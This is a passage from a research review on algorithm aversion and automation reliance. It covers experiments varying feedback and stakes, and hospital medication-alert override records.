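After two errors, the language model was 35 points less persuasive than with a perfect record, while the human was 6 points less persuasive. This resembles the asymmetry from 2015, but the model started so far ahead that it remained at least as persuasive as the human after its errors. On the first question, before either adviser had a record, the model had changed people's minds 83% of the time and the human 50%. The experiment thus showed both appreciation, in the high initial reliance on the model, and aversion, in the steep drop after it erred. But the comparison is not a clean test of leniency towards humans, because nobody told participants who the adviser was, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI.

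Some people keep following a language model after a far worse record. In an earlier experiment in the series, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer to four questions in a row, and participants learned of the error each time. On a fifth question, where they had little confidence in their own answer, 61% still adopted the model's, compared with 95% of those whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. When people had answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence, only 21% switched after four errors, compared with 67% after four correct answers. This fits Lee and Moray's account, in which people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves.

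The evidence suggests that people often start with high expectations of an algorithm, mark it down more than they would a human for visible mistakes, and turn to their own judgement if they think it is as good as the algorithm's. The claim that they leave after one error is therefore much too strong. Even several errors are sometimes too few to make them leave, particularly when they have no confident answer of their own. In all of these experiments, though, the errors were plain to see because the researchers revealed the right answers.

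## Experiments that vary feedback

In most experiments on algorithm aversion, participants see the right answer soon after the forecast. Supervisors at work often wait much longer. A loan officer may need years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

What a supervisor can learn from outcome feedback depends on how soon and how often it comes, whether it covers the system's judgement, the supervisor's or both, and whether it still comes after an override. These properties can vary independently. A yearly audit of prescribing software is late and infrequent and may not cover the physicians' own accuracy, but it can include the alerts they overrode. A biopsy quickly shows whether a program was right about a tumour, but only if the doctor agrees to do one.

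### Forty rounds of immediate feedback

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, gave 143 German students feedback that was favourable in all four respects. In each of 40 rounds, students either forecast whether a share price would rise or fall, or left the forecast to an algorithm. They earned 50 cents for each correct forecast, whether it was theirs or the algorithm's. The price depended on four known factors and a random shock. The algorithm put the factors into the price formula and was right 70% of the time, which was as good as anyone could do. The students knew the formula and the 70% figure. After every round they saw what the price had done, what they had earned so far and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

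Guessing from past prices works about half the time, so each guess cost a student 10 cents on average. Working through the formula by hand matched the algorithm but took far more effort, and only five students did it consistently.

| Rounds | Share of choices for the algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25.2% |
| 6–10 | 42.0% |
| 11–15 | 46.0% |
| 16–20 | 49.4% |
| 21–25 | 51.3% |
| 26–30 | 51.7% |
| 31–35 | 50.3% |
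| 36–40 | 51.1% |

Use of the algorithm doubled, mostly within the first ten rounds, and barely changed after round 20. Filiz and colleagues think the students learned how poor their own forecasts were. This is plausible because the students already knew how good the algorithm was, but the evidence comes from their choices, not from estimates of their own accuracy.

One reason participants still rejected the algorithm about half the time may be that refusing it cost them little money and often seemed to work. A random guess is right half the time on average, so luck can hide the algorithm's advantage for a while. Someone who guesses at random against an algorithm with a 70% chance of being right has about a 36% chance of being level or ahead after five rounds, 12% after 20 and 4% after 40. Luck can therefore explain some early refusals but few of the late ones. Filiz and colleagues conclude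 that some reluctance remains even when people know that it costs them money. They also note that price charts give many people a strong feeling about what comes next, and feedback may not remove that feeling.

The figure of one half is a share of choices, so it doesn't show that half of the students never used the algorithm. In their last five rounds, 79 students used it more often than in their first five, 17 used it less often and 47 used it equally often.

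The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show that feedback caused the increase. The students were also getting practice, and perhaps getting tired, in a session of about 45 minutes in which delegating was the easiest option. *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time* (Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider, 2022) has the same limitation. Its 474 online participants bet on crowdfunding projects over seven rounds and could delegate the decision to an AI system. Adoption rose over time under all conditions of use, but everyone received feedback after each round.

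### Comparing oneself with the aid

In a 1986 experiment by Arkes and others, described in *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), feedback made people use a good rule less. Participants looked at three grades on a student's report card and judged whether the student had made the honours list. They were given a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, which was to answer yes if at least two of the grades were A's. Some were also warned that people who try to beat the rule usually do worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it.

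With feedback, people see a rule that is right 70% of the time fail in three cases out of ten. They may take the failures as a sign that a better rule exists and start looking for one. Filiz and colleagues' students saw failures equally often, but they also saw a running total of what they had lost by refusing the algorithm. Seeing that total could explain why the results differ, although the tasks also differed.

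Liang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that people can use an aid selectively if they can compare its accuracy with theirs. Students judged whether mammograms showed cancer, or which way a cloud of dots was moving, with an aid that they knew was right 70% of the time. Working alone, the typical participant got about 95% of the easy items right and about 52% of the hard ones, little better than chance. Participants received training and summary feedback that let them judge their own skill. They tended to ignore the aid on easy items and rely on it on hard ones.

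The best strategy was to use the aid only on hard items. If half of the items are easy, this gives about 83% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always working alone and 70% for always following the aid. Comparing overall accuracy would have favoured working alone, so people needed to know how well they did on each kind of item.

The task was unusually favourable to selective use of the aid, because participants could see which items were hard and the aid was equally accurate on hard and easy items. A real system may also be less accurate on cases that people find hard.

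People sometimes fail to learn even when each round reveals how both options would have turned out. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 people at a laboratory in Mainz played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against another person with help from a learning algorithm. In each round they made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided whether to switch. When the recommendation differed from their choice, they rejected it 49% of the time in the first 25 rounds and 51% in the last 25.

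The algorithm's advantage was hard to see. Following it consistently raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, this added about 4.6 points on average over 50 rounds, but a player's total typically varied by nearly six points through luck alone.

Players also judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves. The table shows how often they rejected advice in the next round, depending on what they had just done and how it turned out:

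| Result of the round | After accepting advice | After rejecting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
| Loss | 33% | 39% |

After accepting advice, players became more likely to reject later advice if the round ended in a draw rather than a win, but after rejecting advice, they treated a draw as no worse than a win.

Players who had rejected contrary advice and lost were less likely to reject advice again if the rejected advice would have won than if it would only have drawn. If they had won, how the advice would have done had no detectable effect on whether they rejected advice again. Showing people the outcome of advice they overrode may therefore do more to correct bad overrides than to make them reconsider lucky ones.

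Gill and colleagues found no detectable link between how good players' own early choices were and how often they later rejected advice. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people come to use algorithms by discovering their own weakness, although 88 players are too few to rule out a modest link. (They also cite a field study in which diabetes patients relied more on an algorithm after their own mistakes.)

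### When frequent feedback misleads

Frequent feedback can teach people to prefer an adviser whose advice earns them less on average. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. In four of them, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they didn't know, with advice from experienced participants and from an algorithm. Some advice favoured the lottery with the higher average payoff, and some favoured the one that paid more most of the time. People learned to prefer the adviser who favoured the lottery that paid more most of the time, whether that adviser was a human or an algorithm. This often overturned their initial preference for human or algorithmic advice. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was better most of the time.

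For example, suppose one option always pays 10, while another pays 12 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise. The second pays only 8.8 on average, but an adviser who recommends it will look right in 90% of rounds. If people saw only their total for every 20 rounds, the second option would come out ahead about 39% of the time. Less frequent feedback can therefore be more informative when errors are rare but large.

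Skipping checks follows the same pattern. In the earlier example where one recommendation in 100 is wrong and a check catches half of all errors, checking is well worth doing. But the check finds nothing in 199 cases out of 200, so a supervisor who judges by the latest few cases will conclude that checking is a waste of time.

### Judging a system without feedback

When people don't learn whether a system's predictions were correct, they can judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with 301 online workers, who predicted whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers answered, saw a prediction attributed to a machine-learning model, and could then change their answer.

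Lu and Yin first showed workers 20 cases on which people usually feel confident. They set the model's predictions to match the most common human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. The model was right on 70% of the cases in every group, and workers weren't told whether any answer was right. All groups then saw identical predictions on ten more cases. Workers in the groups with higher agreement followed the model more, including when it was wrong, and thought it was more accurate. The highest and lowest agreement groups differed by about half a standard deviation in their tendency to switch to the model's answer.

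Agreement is a poor guide to a model's accuracy for people who are often wrong. Suppose someone is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and a model is right on 90%, with errors unrelated to theirs. The two will agree on only 58% of questions (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A model that always gives the same answers as the person will agree with them on every question but be right on only 60%. Someone judging by agreement would prefer this second model, even though it can't improve their accuracy.

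People's confidence in their own judgment also affects their reliance on a model. In another of Lu and Yin's experiments, people relied less on the model after disagreeing with it on cases where they felt sure, but only if they had also felt sure in the cases where they agreed with it.

Lu and Yin repeated the first experiment with 466 other workers, but after the first 20 cases they told some workers that the model had been right on 50% of those cases and others that it had been right on 80%. Workers who were told 80% relied on the model more, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a detectable overall effect. Feedback can therefore be useful without covering every case, but people can't tell from an overall figure which recommendations to reject. The figure also covered only the model, so workers still had to guess how accurate they were themselves.

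### What an override can hide

A supervisor's own decisions can determine which outcomes they see. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses this with a mathematical model. A decision maker supervises a machine in a high-stakes task, such as deciding which patients need a biopsy, without knowing whether the machine is better at it than they are. They learn whether the machine was right only in cases where they act. If a doctor overrides the machine's recommendation to do a biopsy, there is no result to check the recommendation against.

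In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. The doctor alone would spot 80 of the cancers and the machine 90, and their errors are unrelated. The doctor trusts their own judgement more than the machine's and biopsies only the patients they find suspicious.

| Who spots the cancer | Cancers | Does a biopsy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | Yes |
| Only the doctor | 8 | Yes |
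| Only the machine | 18 | No |
| Neither | 2 | No |

The machine catches 18 cancers that the doctor misses, and the doctor catches 8 that the machine misses. But the biopsy results contain only the 8. After 10,000 patients, the doctor will have seen the machine miss about 80 cancers that they caught, and no case of the reverse. A doctor who judges the machine by the cancers it finds will grow steadily more certain of something false. (Some of the missed cancers will come to light later as illness, perhaps at another hospital.)

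The biopsies do contain some evidence in the machine's favour. Suppose the doctor wrongly suspects 180 of the 900 healthy patients, while the machine wrongly flags one healthy patient in ten. The machine would have cleared 162 of the 180 patients biopsied unnecessarily. The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model takes this into account, so never permanently dismisses a better machine.

But that doctor never settles on trusting the machine either, if the disease is rare enough. Suppose they come to follow it completely. It flags 90 patients with cancer and 90 without, and the 810 healthy patients it correctly clears get no biopsy, so they don't affect the doctor's trust. Say the doctor is weighing whether the machine spots 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, or spots only 70% and wrongly flags 30%. Each confirmed cancer multiplies the odds in favour of the better machine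 by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third. With equal numbers of each, trust falls until the doctor starts overriding the machine again, then recovers, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With these figures, the model's equations imply that this happens whenever fewer than about a third of patients have the disease.

When the disease is common, doctors may keep trusting a machine that is worse than they are. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the doctor uses such a machine. It flags 560 sick patients and 60 healthy ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. It also misses 240 sick patients, compared with the doctor's 160, but a doctor who follows it never investigates those patients and so doesn't see the misses. On average, each batch of results then strengthens the doctor's mistaken trust. In the model, that trust can become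 permanent when more than about 65% of patients have the disease.

Both failures can occur without any dislike of machines, but they require that the doctor learn nothing from cases without a biopsy. A statistician could learn something from those cases, because the better machine in these examples flags fewer healthy patients and more sick ones, which changes how often it recommends a biopsy.

People seem to learn from recommendations they rejected if they find out how those turned out. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, participants received feedback on the AI even if they hadn't used its answer. They changed their stated belief about the AI after 33% of the trials in which they did not rely on it and 30% of those in which they did.

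Feedback didn't make everyone's stated beliefs more accurate, though. Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in 30 trials, although their feedback differed from their expectations as much as other people's did. Their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average at both the start and the end. Among everyone else, the average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

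### When feedback depends on checking

When nobody else supplies feedback, a supervisor can get some by checking recommendations. A check may catch an error, and it also gives evidence about the system that can improve later decisions. The simple checking rule leaves out this second benefit. Suppose a supervisor checks a random 50 of 1,000 recommendations and has a 50% chance of detecting an error in any checked recommendation that contains one. If the error rate has risen to 10%, the supervisor has a 92% chance of finding at least one error, a warning that would be missed without checking.

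*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) uses a computer simulation to explore how a whole group might stop checking AI answers. (A different Biswas, Shreyan, led the study of belief updating.) The paper contains no data on real people. Its 400 simulated users repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Verifying shows them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker signal that is biased in the AI's favor.

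With a poor AI and hard tasks, the simulated users verified answers 29% of the time when other people's habits didn't influence them. Ahana Biswas then made unchecked use more attractive to users who saw their peers doing it. Verification fell to 4% when this influence was moderate and to 0.2% when it was strong. At the moderate level, making checks much easier raised verification only to 12%. Letting users see other people's checks, and be strongly influenced by them, raised it to nearly 100%.

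These results depend heavily on the assumption that people copy what they see, and the simulation can't show how strongly real colleagues do so. An experiment could test this by varying whether people see colleagues checking recommendations and measuring how often they then do their own checks. In the simulation, learning from other people's outcomes made users' levels of trust more alike but hardly changed how much they overrelied on average.

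### The effect of delay

The experiments on feedback provide little evidence about the effect of delaying it. Filiz and colleagues, Gill and colleagues, and Biswas and colleagues all gave people results immediately. Lu and Yin gave no feedback in one experiment and a single figure after 20 cases in another, which changed both the amount of information and its timing. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would need to give two groups the same feedback about the same recommendations, immediately to one and later to the other.

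Delayed feedback must at least postpone learning. A loan officer who makes ten decisions a day and learns the result of each after two years will make about 5,000 decisions before seeing the first result. By then the bank may have replaced the software, in which case the results will be about a system the officer no longer uses.

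## Experiments that vary the stakes

Participants in the feedback experiments had little to lose, whereas a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning may miss a cancer. Researchers can't expose participants to losses like that, so most only describe high stakes, such as a patient's possible death or a company's possible failure, and pay everyone the same small sum whichever scenario they get. A few researchers make participants bear some of the consequences, such as extra unpaid time or a simulated fall.

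The stakes could affect whether people use a system or how much effort they put into checking its recommendations. Under the checking rule, people should check more when an error would do more harm. But high stakes don't justify choosing the less accurate of two advisers. If a program succeeds 70% of the time and a human expert 60%, and failure is equally bad whichever one is used, the program is the better choice for both a weather forecast and a medical scan.

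### Choosing between a program and a human expert

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 143 German students. Each student played a businessperson who could have a service carried out by an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or by human experts with a 60% chance. The student earned €4 if the service succeeded. A card drawn from a pack of ten determined whether it did, with seven winning cards for the algorithm or six for the experts, so choosing the experts cost the student 40 cents on average.

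The odds and the pay were the same for everyone, but each student handled one of six services. Three were serious (driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three were trivial (matchmaking on a dating site, recipes for cooking boxes and weather forecasts). In the serious settings, 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% in the trivial ones. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the reverse because they expected people to think harder about important decisions. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people turned down the better option more often where failure would do more harm.

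Before choosing, students rated the gravity of their setting from 0 to 10. With each extra point, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3). The ratings of "grave" and "trivial" settings were sometimes close. Recipes averaged 7.9 and criminal case files 8.7.

The settings also differed in ways other than gravity. For example, computers have produced weather forecasts for decades, while driverless cars are new. To look for other explanations, Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of splitting the six settings into two groups of three, such as by how familiar the task was or whether it called for human skills like empathy. Only the split by gravity gave a significant difference, though a split by how established automation already was came close to significance (p = 0.056). These comparisons can't separate the effect of gravity from that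 of anything else the three grave settings share, such as the moral weight of putting another person's body or freedom at risk.

Students may also have imagined that the algorithm would fail in worse ways than the experts, for example by crashing rather than arriving late. Someone who cared about the imaginary passengers could then sensibly prefer a human driver, even one slightly more likely to fail. The cards, by contrast, determined only the student's own pay.

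Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, removed most of these differences by using one setting and changing only the consequences. In 2024 they asked 150 students to choose an adviser for a company facing a complex business decision. The options were an experienced management consultant, who succeeded in 60 of 100 such cases, and a specialised computer program, which succeeded in 70. Half the students read that the decision would barely affect the company's turnover and profit. The others read that success would improve both significantly and that failure could threaten the company's existence.

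The table shows the share of students who chose the consultant. The last row follows from subtracting the business students from the total.

| Students | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 17.3% | 30.7% |
| 99 business students | 11.5% | 36.2% |
| 51 other students | 30.4% | 21.4% |

The overall difference of 13 points is just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.056), and its 95% interval runs from about zero to 27 points. Since Filiz and colleagues had predicted the direction this time, a one-sided test is defensible and would give p ≈ 0.03. They put more weight on the business students, for whom the difference was clearly significant (p = 0.008), and suggest that these students found the scenario more familiar. The difference was in the opposite direction among the other students, though there were few of them and this could easily be chance.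 Even so, because the effect appeared in only one part of the sample, it is less convincing than a p-value of 0.008 would normally imply.

A successful decision earned students €1 whether or not the company's survival depended on it, so choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents on average in both versions. Filiz and colleagues reason that higher pay in the serious version would have made no sense, because each student saw only one version and could not have noticed the difference. But a student could still respond to a €50 prize without knowing that someone else was offered €1. Both experiments therefore show how people respond to a story about consequences for others when acting on it costs them almost nothing. Someone whose own savings depended on the choice might consider the odds more carefully.

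### Where higher stakes had no effect, or the opposite one

Results from other studies of described stakes differ. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) used short written cases, or vignettes, and found that people's stated distrust of algorithms depended on the task, including how objective it seemed. But objectivity probably doesn't explain the 2023 result, because students were more willing to let an algorithm choose recipes and match couples than read scans, even though the first two tasks are more a matter of taste.

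In their 2021 work on erring algorithms, Renier and colleagues varied how much an algorithm's error harmed the person affected, who might, for example, wrongly lose a job offer or a loan. The size of the harm did not change how averse people were to the algorithm or how strongly they demanded that someone improve it. This may be compatible with the experiments with the students, because Renier's participants were reacting to an error that had already happened, while the students were choosing an adviser before anything had gone wrong. A person could resent large and small errors equally and still want a human adviser when more is at stake.

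Filiz and colleagues point out that neither vignette study made the algorithm recognisably better than the alternative or paid people for choosing well. Preferring a human in those studies could therefore be reasonable.

In a simulated military task, people seemed to rely more on automation when the risk was higher. Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, had 40 people choose convoy routes using an automated map of past attacks and advice from a human. When an attack was more likely, people followed the human adviser less, although they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each source. But the adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-risk scenario always recommended a route that contradicted the record of attacks, so people had good grounds to ignore the advice whoever it came from.

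*In Automation We Trust* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) used the same task with 126 students, each of whom saw a single conflict between the map and an intelligence officer on video. Students who rated the situation as riskier reported more trust in the officer, but their trust in the map was unrelated to their risk rating. Pearson and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier result. However, they measured trust rather than reliance. They also didn't vary the danger but had students rate the risk after choosing a route, so the experiment can't show that risk caused the extra trust.

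The effect of higher stakes can also depend on the scenario. In a 2010 route-planning experiment by Perkins and colleagues, people relied less on an automated planner when the cover story included more road hazards. They had no human adviser to turn to instead, so the lower reliance may reflect the same caution that leads people to check more elsewhere.

Skitka also varied the stakes in the written exercise in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about an engine fire. The nearest airport was close in half of the choices and far away in the other half, where shutting down the wrong engine would be much more dangerous. Distance had no detectable effect on the students' choices. They kept following the more reliable source, which is the right policy whether the airport is near or far.

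Skitka's students and those of Filiz and colleagues both knew the odds, but only Filiz's students seemed to depart from them when the stakes rose. This may be because Skitka's students compared many combinations of odds in a row, which kept the numbers in front of them. They also had only gauges to consult, and no human expert. Perhaps higher stakes increase the appeal of a human expert more than they increase distrust of computers, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

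### Checking at a simulated height

The participants who chose between advisers had nothing to check. To study checking, researchers need a task in which people can examine the basis for a recommendation and a wrong decision has bad consequences.

Hösterey used virtual reality to vary the stakes in a doctoral dissertation on trust and behaviour under risk. In one experiment, 65 people repaired a transmitter on a virtual planet. To reach each fault, they walked across a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Before stepping out, they had to work out whether the atmosphere would damage the ramp and, if so, which of six alloys would protect it. If they got this wrong, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't hurry back fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white.

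One group's aid narrowed down the possible atmospheric conditions, so they still had to look up some instrument readings to finish the task. The other group's aid named the condition and recommended an alloy, so they could skip the readings, although they were instructed to verify every diagnosis. Both aids were always right, but the participants did not know this.

People with the complete diagnosis looked up fewer of the readings they needed to confirm it. But they checked more readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, and took about 43 seconds for each repair rather than 39. Their checking declined as the session went on, much more sharply near the ground than at height. The group with the more limited aid checked about equally at both heights, since they could not do the task without checking.

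People checked more at 70 metres but reported no less trust in the aid, as they should under the checking rule. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown the change in checking.

Every participant worked at both heights, so the difference can't come from having more cautious people in one condition. But the aid never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the extra checks would have caught one. The analysis also left out three people who never checked anything, which matters because they may be the people whose behaviour danger doesn't change. Risk did not remove the problem either, since people with the complete diagnosis checked less than the other group even at 70 metres.

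Participants also found the height less frightening as the session went on. If fear kept them checking, a person who works with a dangerous system every day may lose that extra care within weeks, but a single session is too short to test this.

Milder consequences may be too weak to change behaviour. In 2020, Sato and colleagues told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. The threat had no overall effect on performance, attention or trust, although under high workload the threatened group trusted the aid slightly more. The aid only gathered and analysed information, and Hösterey's group with the limited aid also did not change their behaviour, even at 70 metres. People using such aids still do most of the task themselves, so they have little checking to skip.

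Risk may also affect how closely people's behaviour follows their trust. In Chancey and Handley's *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2016), 88 people flew a simulated aircraft with a warning system that was 60% or 90% reliable. The researchers told one group that poor performance would extend the session without extra pay. In that group only, trust helped explain how the system's errors changed people's response to it. Similarly, when Hösterey compared systems of different reliability, one single-question measure of trust accounted for part of the link between reliability and behaviour, but only under risk.

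When a mistake has no consequences, participants who doubt an aid may still follow it for reasons unrelated to trust, such as finishing sooner. Low-stakes experiments could therefore underestimate how much people check recommendations in dangerous jobs. Hösterey concludes that even under risk, trust measures are a limited substitute for observing behaviour.

### Making people accountable

Supervisors can also have a reputation to lose. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper on countermeasures to automation bias, considers social accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone else. This expectation had already reduced other biases in judgement.

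In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on accountability and automation bias, using students in a simulated cockpit. Automation bias fell when students were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give a person a reason to check the gauges, because a missed mistake would count against them. This fits the researchers' earlier finding about students who shifted responsibility to the automated aid.

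The same approach had no significant effect on professional pilots' performance when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of those in their 1998 simulator study. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only after the fact, and it may simply show that conscientious pilots feel accountable and check their instruments.

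One plausible reason for the difference is that pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little, whereas students arrive with no such responsibility. If so, reminding hospital or airline staff of a duty they already have is unlikely to produce the improvement seen in the students.

Accountability might also make people more reluctant to use a system. The instructions in the 2026 experiment described the consultant as "highly respected". A manager who followed the consultant's advice and saw the company fail would have a better excuse than one who had trusted a computer program, even though the program was more likely to be right. The students did not have to justify their choice to anyone, so the experiment can't test this explanation. Researchers could test it by telling some participants they must defend the result and others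 they must defend how they chose.

### From simulated to real danger

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) studied 30 people driving a Toyota Corolla on real roads, where they could get hurt. The car's driving support steered and controlled speed while the driver supervised. The researchers recorded the drivers' trust, perceived risk, behaviour and physiology in different driving conditions, and report that the support encouraged a positive attitude to safety. But heavier traffic increases a driver's workload as well as the danger, so differences between driving conditions can't show how danger alone affects supervision.

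The evidence that high stakes make people more careful is stronger than the evidence that they make people reluctant to rely on automation. The height experiment observed checking directly and compared the same people under different stakes. The evidence for reluctance comes mainly from one experiment with very different settings and a follow-up with a borderline result, both at the same university. It also concerns a choice between a program and a human expert, so it may not apply to a supervisor whose only alternative is to do the work alone.

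Higher stakes may well make people both slower to adopt an automated system and more careful in checking it. Doctors, for example, might be slow to adopt an accurate diagnostic program but check it diligently once they had it. None of these experiments had the same people decide both whether to use a system and whether to check it, so they don't measure how often reluctance and care occur together. There is also no experimental evidence that people facing real danger reject a system they know to be better, or that the extra checking lasts for months and catches more errors.

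## Records of overrides in hospitals, courts and businesses

A prescribing system logs each alert and what the physician did next, and a court records each defendant's risk score and whether the judge released them. Unlike the experiments on stakes, these records cover decisions with real consequences, made by people who have often used the same system for months or years.

The main weakness of such records is that they rarely show what would have happened under the other option. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. People who override a recommendation may also have information that the system lacks. A physician who overrides an allergy alert may have just learned from the patient that the chart was wrong, but the log will show only that the physician ignored a warning.

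### Medication alerts

Physicians override most medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies with data from 2000 to 2017, in which override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. When dangerous orders are rare, most alerts are false, so high override rates are to be expected. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians reviewed patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate.

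Nanji and colleagues (2014), whose study is in the review, did this for several kinds of alert in outpatient practices. Multiplying the override rate for each kind by the share of overrides that the reviewers approved gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 alerts:

| Alert about | Overridden | Rightly overridden | Wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug allergy | 77 | 71 | 6 |
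| An interaction between drugs | 60 | 7 | 53 |
| The patient's age | 79 | 31 | 48 |
| The patient's kidney function | 78 | 9 | 69 |
| A drug outside the approved list | 85 | 48 | 37 |

Physicians overrode allergy alerts more often than drug interaction alerts, but they wrongly overrode more than eight times as many drug interaction alerts. A hospital that used override rates to decide which alerts needed attention would mistakenly start with allergy alerts.

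Reviewers approved far more overrides in a 2018 study of intensive care units by Wong and colleagues. Physicians in that study overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and reviewers approved 87.5% of those overrides. They also approved 82% of the overrides of interaction alerts. In the outpatient study, the figure was 12% for both kinds of alert. This may be because intensive care staff watch their patients closely, which makes "will monitor" a better reason for overriding an alert. The two studies may also have used different software and criteria, so the contrast doesn't show that physicians in intensive care have better judgement.

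Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but they could all have made the same mistakes. They worked from the charts and often accepted a physician's stated intention to monitor the patient without confirming that the physician had done so.

Overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate do seem to be followed by harm more often. Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. In a separate study of dose alerts, the rates were 5.0 and 1.3. Hindsight could explain part of the gap, because a reviewer who reads in the chart that a patient was harmed may judge the override more harshly.

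Physicians may keep making inappropriate overrides partly because harm rarely follows, so most of these overrides look appropriate to the physicians who made them. In the dose figures, an adverse event followed about 5% of inappropriate overrides and about 1% of appropriate ones. A physician would need hundreds of cases to notice this difference, and would also have to recognise each harm and trace it to the order.

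### The number and repetition of alerts

Hospital staff often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", which could mean at least two things. Clinicians may get too many alerts at once to sort the useful ones from the rest, in which case hospitals should remove uninformative alerts. Or they may respond less and less to an alert as they get used to it, in which case hospitals should retire or redesign old alerts.

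In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and about 326,000 alerts for drug interactions and allergies.

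The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. The likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. It also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled had no detectable effect.

If each extra reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians accept as well as the share. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders the clinician would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five about 10%, or 0.49.

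This assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those with more reminders may have had patients with more pressing problems, although the analysis adjusted for the number of other illnesses. Low acceptance could also cause repeated reminders. If a clinician ignores a vaccine reminder, the vaccine is still due at the next visit and the reminder may appear again.

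Ancker and colleagues tracked six reminders from the month each was introduced and found no sign that acceptance declined after an initial peak. Six reminders are too few to show that novelty never affects acceptance, and Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses did decline. In that study, alerts prompted physicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

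The same clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts (0.9% for nurse practitioners and 0.2% for physicians). At that rate, the physicians may well have abandoned the alerts, though the log isn't enough to establish this.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, reviewed 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, which it did by the number of alerts. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that physicians with alert fatigue would override all kinds of alert at similar rates, because they would no longer be paying attention to the content. If physicians wrongly override drug-interaction alerts in particular, they may instead be underestimating the danger of interactions, and cutting the number of alerts would not correct that.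 They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

Prescribing software can be useful even when physicians override most of its alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of evidence on patient safety, reports that systems that check medication orders are associated with fewer medication errors and, on weaker evidence, fewer adverse drug events. The few alerts that physicians accept may prevent enough harm to justify the rest.

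### Insulin doses chosen by patients

A person with type 1 diabetes has to decide several times a day how much insulin to take. Too little leaves blood sugar too high, and too much can make it dangerously low. An algorithm can recommend a dose, but the patient can ignore it. Unlike a physician responding to an alert, the patient finds out within hours how the dose worked and suffers the consequences.

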